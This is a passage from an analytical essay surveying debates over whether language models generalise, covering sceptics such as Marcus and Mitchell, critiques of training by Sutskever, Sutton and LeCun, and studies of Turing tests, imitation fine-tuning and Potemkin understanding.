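Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues found general intelligence in current models only by lowering the standard. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and stress reliable performance in new situations. Benchmarks, by contrast, consist of known kinds of task, and developers can train on them or on closely resembling artificial questions. Marcus and his co-authors mention medical tests in which models stayed accurate without key inputs but became unstable after small changes.

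They are also unpersuaded by language models' correct solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cite Terence Tao's view that these mostly reflect fast searching and recombination of existing techniques. This is their least convincing point, because much of the mathematics people publish also recombines existing techniques.

The main argument for this view is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new photographs. They generalised only to new cases of the same kind, which doesn't show that they could reason about people in other ways. The example does not fit easily with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which concerns what an agent achieves and not how it does so. By that definition,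 an unusual inner process matters only if it leads to worse results somewhere.

Quattrociocchi also worked on an experiment that looked for such a process. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six language models the homepage text of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining the word. The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose expert staff assess outlets against fixed criteria. The models flagged between 85 and 97 per cent of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They did less well with the reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets.

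In the most informative test, the researchers withheld the homepage and gave the models only the web address. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. Models that do nearly as well without the page are probably relying on what their training text contained about the outlet. This is good evidence about where the answers come from, but weaker evidence of a defect, since a journalist who knows an outlet well would also answer from its reputation. Relying on reputation rather than the page would matter for an outlet founded last month, or an old one with new owners.

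In a second experiment, 50 people without expertise and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at each outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups rated, the people's verdicts matched NewsGuard's no better than chance. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but were less accurate on the reliable ones, and they rejected 77 per cent of the outlets that the people had accepted. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked openness about ownership highly, much as professional fact-checkers do, while the people cared more about tone and writing style.

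Loru and colleagues conclude that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors". They call the result *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces checking. In Scientific American, the researchers dropped the "may" and wrote that models match human responses for reasons that "bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Their data do not support a claim that strong. A model's ranking of criteria is also output, so it is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict. The people in the comparison did no better than chance, so differing from them is hardly a fault. Marcus and his co-authors also cite the study as evidence that people withheld judgment in doubtful cases while models stayed confident. But both groups had to give a final verdict of reliable or unreliable, and the study mainly compares those verdicts and the criteria each group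 chose.

### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, bases her sceptical case on how AI systems perform rather than on what happens inside them. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she accepts that they have won olympiad gold medals and helped to solve long-standing problems. But she argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, and not in AI. A system may solve an advanced mathematics problem but fail an elementary one, or answer a question correctly but get it wrong when somebody rewords it.

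This would undermine exams as well as conversation as evidence of broad competence. We trust a law exam because people who pass it can usually do other legal work. The exam's designers assumed that candidates had not memorised thousands of books and much of the internet, and Mitchell argues that when this assumption is false, a pass may not predict the same things.

She also gives an example of why it matters how a system reaches its answers. A neural network described in a 2018 paper was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. A clinic that put a ruler in every photograph would presumably have got many false alarms.

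The failures Mitchell describes in detail come from studies published in 2025 or earlier, and developers often fix particular failures quickly, so these examples can't show how uneven the newest models are. But her general claim is about correlations between skills, and researchers can check it by giving many models many different tasks.

### Do sceptics keep changing the test?

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insects, objects that many sceptics are ready to explain away any success. He thinks this is an old habit. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young African woman, because printers did not believe she could have written her poems, and certified that she had. She had passed an oral examination much like the one Turing recommended, but it did not persuade Thomas Jefferson, who later accepted that the poems existed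 but still denied that she was a poet. When crows made tools, sceptics also attributed it to instinct, then to conditioned reflexes, then to a specialised adaptation.

Gilestro uses the term "mimicry trap" for the pattern in which someone already sure that a certain kind of being lacks an ability reinterprets any evidence of that ability as imitation. He asks sceptics about language models what result would make them concede if the models keep improving as they have over the past five years. The answer must describe a test that somebody could run, apply the same standard to people and animals, and be fixed in advance.

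Changing the test is sometimes right. Researchers had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after Deep Blue won without it. Gilestro accepts that a single revision can be reasonable, but he is too quick to accuse Loru and colleagues of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. He says they call superior performance an illusion, and cites 85 to 97 per cent agreement with experts. But that range covers only the unreliable outlets, and the study compared people with the Gemini agents, not with the six models. Withholding the homepage was also a fair test, because a collapse in accuracy would have counted against the researchers' view.

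His question is still a good one to put to each sceptical claim separately.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models need examples close to every case they handle (Chollet, of deep learning in 2019) | Fast learning of tasks that developers could not have foreseen |
| Models rate news outlets by reputation and verbal cues (Loru and colleagues) | Equal accuracy on outlets founded after training ended |
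| High benchmark scores give way under novelty (Marcus and co-authors) | Scores that hold up in conditions nobody trained for |
| Skill at one task does not predict skill at similar ones (Mitchell) | Strong correlations between similar tasks |
| Models generate text without reference to meaning (Bender and colleagues) | Unclear without a test for meaning |

Chollet comes closest to giving the kind of answer Gilestro wants. He allowed in 2019 that deep learning might turn out to generalise more strongly, and said the evidence would be how much data and built-in knowledge a system needs to reach a given level of skill on tasks its developers did not anticipate. His paper that year also included his first ARC puzzles. Better scores on such puzzles count against his view of deep learning, unless developers achieved them by training the system on similar puzzles.

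Epistemia can be tested as a hypothesis about how models rate news outlets. But *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, which builds on the idea, treats the associated bias as a "structural and intrinsic characteristic" of systems that generate text. If the bias is intrinsic, no performance could show that a model is free of it.

Gilestro finds the same problem in the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that intelligence requires handling meanings, that language models handle only the form of text, and that they therefore have no intelligence. The conclusion follows, but no output could count against it unless Floridi explains how to tell whether a system is handling meanings. Bender's claim about meaning needs a similar explanation. Gilestro thinks research could bear on the question, such as studies of models trained on images as well as text. The claim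 may be true, but until somebody specifies a test, an accountant can't use it to predict which of a chat model's audits will go wrong. Chollet and Mitchell suggest checks she could make, on accounts unlike those in the training text and on tasks that closely resemble the ones the model already does well.

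## The case that generalisation is real but limited by how models are trained

Some of the best-known critics of current training methods accept that language models generalise to some degree, but think they do it poorly because of how developers train them, and that a different method would do better. On this view, a good conversation mainly shows what a model has been trained to do. Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun all argue along these lines, but each blames a different part of training. They may be right, but they aren't neutral, because each has a company building an alternative. Sutskever's had raised $3 billion by November 2025, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports a $1 billion first round for LeCun's.

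### Two students of competitive programming

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel about a failure he found hard to reconcile with chat models' results on difficult tests. A user points out a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model brings back the old one.

Sutskever had two explanations. The first was that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. The second, which he developed further, was about how companies choose what to train on. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build. He suspects that they take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which they want the next release to do well. If models also generalise poorly, their test scores will overstate how useful they are for ordinary work. His account of what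 companies do was a guess, based partly on hearsay.

Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the 100-hour student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the 10,000-hour student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train on them all.

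The analogy is more useful for judging evidence of ability than for explaining what is wrong with training. Practice did not harm the student who spent 10,000 hours on it, and the other student would not lose her talent by practising more. But success after 10,000 hours is weaker evidence of talent than success after 100, as Chollet argued about skill in general. Similarly, good conversation is weaker evidence of broad competence when developers have trained the model on millions of sample answers.

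Sutskever had no better name for what the 100-hour student has than the "it" factor. He argued that people in general have something similar. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data that a model trains on and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Evolution could explain this for sight, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years, but it is a less likely explanation for mathematics and programming, which are recent. Sutskever concluded that people have a better way of learning. This is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily follow, because evolution might still have produced the more general abilities that mathematics relies on.

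Part of the answer may be what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake before the game ends, and a learner driver can tell when she is driving badly. Sutskever thinks people's value functions are remarkably robust, but he expects that anything people or models do with a value function they could do more slowly without one. He has ideas about a deeper principle but declined to discuss them, so nobody outside his company can assess them. He also allowed that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to copy.

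### Sutton on goals

Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, objects to imitation itself. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a learner needs some way to find out that it was wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings more reward. A prediction about the world is right if the predicted thing happens. But a language model learns what a person would say, and nothing during a conversation defines the right thing to say. Even if the user's reply is unexpected, the model's weights don't change.

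Patel objected that models do have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton answered that this isn't a real goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Patel then pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case, because its consequences can be computed, while those of acting in the physical world must be learned.

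With this concession, his objection about goals applies mainly to training objectives based on examples, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides a standard of right and wrong wherever a program can check the result.

Sutton also told Patel that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, "will not make you generalize well". It finds a solution to the training problems. If only one solution fits them all, a network may find it, but he wouldn't call that generalisation. If several fit, he sees nothing in gradient descent that favours the one that will work on new problems, and he thinks researchers adjust their systems by hand until they get that one.

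He is right that the loss does not distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well. But "nothing" is too strong. Something about Reizinger and colleagues' small networks or their training favoured equal counts of a's and b's, though not reliably, even where training did not require them.

Sutton also thinks most researchers have picked the wrong example of a learner. He argues that nobody shows an infant how to move its muscles, and that squirrels learn a great deal without schooling. Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* noticed that the two were partly discussing different things, because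 Patel wanted to explain science and engineering while Sutton was thinking of infants.

By 2026 Sutton had founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they put more weight on chat models no longer learning once people start to use them. They argue from their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They say artificial training data can't remove this need, because human experts must first decide what good data would look like. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Someone would have to understand the problem before they could generate useful data for it, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need that person.

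Catastrophic forgetting is a technical obstacle to learning in use. A network that updates all its weights after each new example tends to damage what it already knew. Sutton and Javed propose giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most barely move, and continually adding units with random weights for training to shape. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", but he and Javed have yet to demonstrate the cure, which they hope to do over the next couple of years.

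### Patel's reply

Patel replied in October 2025 with *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. His main claim is that imitation and learning from reward are the same kind of learning. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long and the model earns more reward the better it predicts the true token.

A short calculation supports him. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the true next token. Suppose the model picks a token according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, and reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that increases p:

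∇p = p × ∇log p

Next-token training follows ∇log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. For a single token, imitation and trial and error change the weights in the same direction, but the change from imitation is on average 1/p times as large. The difference is small at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.001 the change from imitation is a thousand times larger, because imitation shows the model the right token, while a model learning by trial and error must first produce it by chance.

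Patel's practical argument is the same point on a larger scale. A network with random weights would never write an olympiad proof or a whole application worth rewarding, so developers had to start with imitation. Borrowing Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel, he argues that a society can't go straight from water wheels to solar panels, but burning coal first doesn't prevent it from making the switch later. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, started with records of human games and still became superhuman. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games and played better than AlphaGo.

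Patel accepts that imitation still rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. He thinks the more important question is whether imitation helps a model learn from the truth later, which experiments on reinforcement learning can test. Sutton had already replied that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but that in the past researchers who did so always became attached to it and lost to those who relied on learning and computation. Sutton admitted he was speculating about the reason.

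Their positions were closer by 2026. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, provided the model kept learning afterwards. He still doubted that developers could adapt an existing model, because his methods have to shape the network's learning from the start.

Patel agrees that current models lack continual learning, need far too much data and depend on a finite stock of human text. He adds that a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive a single verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information, while an animal learns from everything it sees as it acts. Models can learn things within one conversation, and he suspects that developers could extend this ability into something like continual learning, though he says he is agnostic about how well it would work.

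### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at AMI Labs, blames the training data. He thinks text contains too little information for learning how the world works, and has argued for years that a small child takes in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from its training text. His figures changed a lot between *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) and *World Models* (LeCun, 2026).

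| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Visual data in 16,000 waking hours | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3 |

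The 2026 sum for the child is 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second. If the model were trained on 20 trillion tokens of text instead of 30 trillion, its total would be 60 terabytes, and the child's would still be less than twice as large. A child would take in as much data as the model's entire training text in about 300 waking hours on the 2024 figures, and in roughly 12,500 hours, or just over three years, on the 2026 figures. Most of the child's lead has gone, mainly because LeCun cut his estimate for each nerve fibre by a factor of ten. Since he still draws much the same conclusion, the argument can't depend on volume alone.

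LeCun's argument also seems to conflict with Sutskever's. Sutskever is impressed that people learn so much from so little data, whereas LeCun says a child has had more data than the model, but they are counting different things. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a blog post by the parent of a baby, gives a deliberately high estimate that a child hears 105 million words by the age of four. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, some 190,000 times as many. Children are therefore extremely efficient learners when data is measured in words, but have no such advantage when it is measured in bytes.

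Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and much of childhood takes place in the same few rooms. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the podcast host Fridman put a similar objection to LeCun in 2024, saying that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive, and that most human knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records a further answer from him, that this kind of learning needs redundancy. A system that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data can do so only if the visible parts contain clues to them. That is a fair reply, but it means we can infer little from the number of bytes about how much a learner can get from them.

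Children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason. They still have touch, hearing and movement, so this doesn't refute LeCun's belief that intelligence needs contact with some environment. But it is evidence against measuring that contact by how much data the optic nerve carries.

The comparison also leaves out what evolution supplied. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a training set, though it could have passed on good ways to learn. LeCun seems to accept this in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), which proposes an outer process modelled on evolution to find a learning system's starting state. The paper also stresses that children choose what to look at and when to act, while current models depend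 on human experts to collect the data and arrange the stages of training. A child's 115 terabytes come partly from the child's own experiments, which help to separate causes from coincidences.

### Predicting states of the world

LeCun instead proposes a world model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. An agent can then plan by trying actions in the model and choosing the ones that lead closest to its goal.

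Such a model could in principle predict video pixel by pixel, as a language model predicts text token by token. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had tried this for about ten years without success. When a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that there will be a wall, but it cannot predict the texture of the carpet. An objective that scores every pixel requires it to predict that texture anyway.

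His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts a summary, or code, of what the camera will see. One network encodes the current view, another encodes a later view, and a third predicts the later code from the earlier one and the action taken. Training reduces the gap between the predicted code and the real one. The encoders could make that gap zero by giving every scene the same code, so training must also force the codes to carry information. Other researchers still aim to generate the details. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build large generative models that simulate the world, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

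LeCun's record as a critic of language models is mixed. In a 2024 lecture he argued that if each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models write out reasoning of that length and often reach the right answer, because they can recover from errors by abandoning a bad approach and starting again. In the same lecture he listed mathematics among the things such models were not good at. By April 2026, he was asking why AI can win olympiad medals but can't clear a dinner table. The 2024 lecture had also made the point about physical tasks, which has held up much better.

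### Learning to drive

Driving is the usual example of human sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. LeCun says a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, and Sutskever says ten. A writer for Transformer, who had to log 50 supervised hours in Florida, reported in July 2026 that Waymo's self-driving system had driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours of driving covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system had driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads.

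That ratio exaggerates the difference. Waymo's total grows with every trip its cars make, so it overstates how far they had to drive to become competent. Waymo also needs to drive much better than somebody who has just passed a test, because it carries the public. And the teenager had years of practice at seeing before she started learning to drive. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. He takes this as a sign of efficient learning, since a five-year-old has seen little variety, but he admits that evolution may explain it.

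Simulation has reduced the need to train self-driving cars on real roads. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton and Javed for Sequoia Capital, told them that many newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulators and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and correct them whenever they differed from reality. He would like the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. He objects to the human labour involved, but that isn't evidence that the resulting cars drive badly.

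In April 2026 LeCun was still asking for a "Level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, and a robot that can do housework. Waymo's cars were carrying passengers but did not meet that standard. In July Transformer noted that a Waymo might still drive in inexplicable circles.

A fairer comparison with the teenager would be a system that has already learned from watching the world and then gets a few dozen hours of practice. V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of LeCun's architecture, comes close to this for robots. Its developers trained it on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and then on a small amount of robot data. A robot using it could move objects on command without having seen them before, so it generalised to new cases of the same kind after little practice. It still could not do what LeCun expects of any ten-year-old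 at the dinner table, even though it had watched far more than any child has.

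## Whether good conversation predicts other abilities

If a candidate explains a tax rule clearly and answers difficult questions about it, an interviewer will usually conclude, reasonably, that she can apply the rule. Whether the same inference is reasonable for chat models depends on how often they can talk well about tasks they can't do.

### Why the inference works for people

People's abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. They summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the average, we can write a person's score on a test as

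score = λg + r

Here g is her level on the general factor, λ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and r is whatever is specific to her and that test. If the r terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. For illustration, suppose λ is 0.8 for interviews and 0.7 for bookkeeping. The correlation is then 0.56, so a good interview is some evidence of good bookkeeping even if the interview doesn't cover bookkeeping.

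People also find it hard to explain something well without knowing much about it, and follow-up questions like those in Turing's viva make it even harder.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account of why short exams work for people. It treats a person's understanding of a concept as a function that labels every relevant string valid or invalid, and only one such function is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal her mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct understanding could get entirely right.

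A test that shows understanding in people may not show it in a machine, which may misunderstand things in ways that no person does. Suppose 100 strings each either fit a concept or don't, and a machine could have learned any of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them. Only a test of all 100 strings could guarantee that it had learned the right one. In a simpler case, a machine might add only the last two digits of each number. Hardly any pupil would believe that rule, so a teacher wouldn't think to test for it.

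### What a good explanation is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all candidates are competent at some task, and that competent candidates explain it well 90 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 10 per cent. A good explanation is then nine times as likely to come from a competent candidate, so by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of competence from 50 to 90 per cent.

Suppose competent models explain the task well 98 per cent of the time and incompetent models 90 per cent. A competent model is then only 98/90, or about 1.09, times as likely as an incompetent one to give a good explanation.

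| Invented example | Competent, explains well | Incompetent, explains well | Chance of competence after a good explanation | Chance of competence after a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Models | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |

The model's explanation may well be better than the person's, but it is much weaker evidence of competence, because an incompetent model would probably have given one just as good. A bad explanation, though, is five times as likely to come from an incompetent model as from a competent one, so conversation can help to identify incompetent models even when it provides little evidence that a model is competent.

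Asking for more explanations raises confidence in a model's competence only slowly. If each explanation were independent evidence, it would take 26 good ones in a row to reach 90 per cent confidence. They are unlikely to be independent, since an incompetent model that can produce one polished explanation can probably produce another.

### Passing for human

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. Users still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, takes ELIZA's success as evidence of the Turing test's limits.

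The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since run several Turing tests with language models. In the first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games and people passed in 66 per cent. ELIZA passed in 22 per cent, slightly more often than GPT-3.5. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4 passed in 54 per cent and people in 67 per cent.

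*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used Turing's three-player game, which is probably harder for a machine than the one-to-one conversations of the 2024 test. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. A judge who was guessing would pick the machine half the time.

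In some games the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave it details of the game and recent news. In others they also gave it the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, mostly replied in fewer than five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop.

| Machine | Chosen as human by students | Chosen as human by Prolific participants | Overall |
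|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success, though instructions about slang and punctuation can't have taught it unrelated skills such as accountancy. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, despite being far more capable at almost everything else. In these comparisons, success in this game therefore had little to do with competence at other tasks.

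The judges' questions help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 per cent, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style. Some who judged ELIZA to be human thought that an AI wouldn't be so rude. Judges were among the most accurate when they decided a partner was human because it didn't know something, and the model's persona included an instruction not to show wide knowledge.

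Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and only indirectly measures intelligence. They also argue that simple tricks can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, because in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a fair point about its skill at imitation, but the median game had eight messages, and few of them contained a difficult request. The results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in the demanding oral examination Turing had in mind.

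### Language and thought in the brain

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, distinguishes two steps in the usual inference from language to intelligence. People treat good use of language as evidence of understanding, and understanding as evidence of intelligence. He thinks people normally take language at face value and assume that whatever produced it can think. He warns that this is risky with language models, because a likely continuation of a text may not be true.

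In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. They distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language in the world). An English speaker uses formal competence to accept "a beautiful five days" and reject "a days", and functional competence to work out that a fifteen-year-old can't go to a bar.

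Their evidence for the distinction comes from the human brain. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, becomes active when people hear, read or produce sentences. It does not respond when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or listen to music. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about causes.

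Aphasia shows that people can think without language. Inferring ability from conversation relies on the converse claim, that using language well requires thinking well, and a chess player who has lost her speech is not a counterexample to that. The brain scans are better evidence against it, because they suggest that different parts of the brain handle language and thought, so a system might be capable of one without the other.

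A chapter by David Watkins and Stefanie Tellex for the forthcoming book *Designing an Intelligence* has the same gap. In the summary on Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), they compare language models to sophisticated "calculators" for words, and say Turing was wrong to think language without a body is a sufficient test of intelligence. The title presumably mentions elephants because they are intelligent but don't write. That would show that intelligence doesn't require language, which doesn't contradict Turing. To refute him, Watkins and Tellex need an example of something that converses well under hard questioning but lacks intelligence. They think language models are an example, but whether these models lack intelligence is the point in dispute.

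There are also doubts about how far the brain evidence applies. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use different parts of an adult brain even if they developed together in childhood, and that language may shape thought in ways aphasia studies don't test. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the distinction is much less clear for general knowledge of the world than for arithmetic. A model's internal parts also don't have to divide up as a brain's do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises the possibility that developers will need new architectures or training methods to produce such a division.

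Mahowald and colleagues themselves note that people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so a model can learn a good deal of it from text. Conversation also involves more than grammar, and a model that correctly answers hard questions about tax has shown some functional competence. The distinction between formal and functional competence is a good reason to distrust fluency on its own, but a much weaker reason to distrust answers that somebody has checked.

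### Training a model to sound better

Researchers can test the connection directly by training a model to converse better and then checking whether anything else improves. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, drawn mainly from public ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

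Training the models to imitate ChatGPT did not, however, improve their scores on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models also did not improve on a general knowledge exam or a programming test.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's manner. Where ChatGPT used a list, the untrained model also used one 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained model 81 per cent. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57 per cent of the untrained model's answers and 98 per cent of the most heavily trained model's, the same as for ChatGPT. When nearly every answer sounds authoritative, readers can't use a confident tone to tell right answers from wrong ones. One imitation model explained a reinforcement learning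 method in a tidy list much like ChatGPT's, but the explanation was completely wrong.

The raters weren't experts and had limited time, so they were unlikely to notice errors like this. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. But imitation could teach facts when the examples were close to the test. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 27 on Natural Questions after training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers in the same style. We would expect this if training improves whatever the examples cover, and general conversation covers only a little of any one subject.

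*LIMA* (2023) showed that a model may need few examples to learn to converse well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. None of these examples was a dialogue, but the model could still hold a coherent conversation, and adding 30 hand-made dialogues greatly improved its conversation. On 300 test prompts, raters judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

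Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style to use. If they are right, a pleasant manner is almost no evidence of a model's abilities, because developers can add it to a strong or weak base model with a thousand examples. But the content of the answers would still reflect what the base model had learned. LIMA failed only four of 20 prompts unlike its training examples. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the base model contributed more than style.

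*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared two copies of a base model, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The second was much better at mathematics. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to mathematics questions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers more often, even though many of them were wrong. A language model might give more weight to style than a mathematics teacher would. But developers often use language models as judges, so a model can win a chat comparison on mathematics questions while being worse at mathematics.

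### Explaining an idea and using it

Those experiments used general chat. Mancoridis and colleagues instead tested whether models that explain an idea correctly can also use it, as an interviewer would infer. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce their own and edit partial ones.

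The models gave a correct definition 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked for an example and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They also got about 27 per cent of the yes-or-no questions on recognising examples wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers report this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme as required, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

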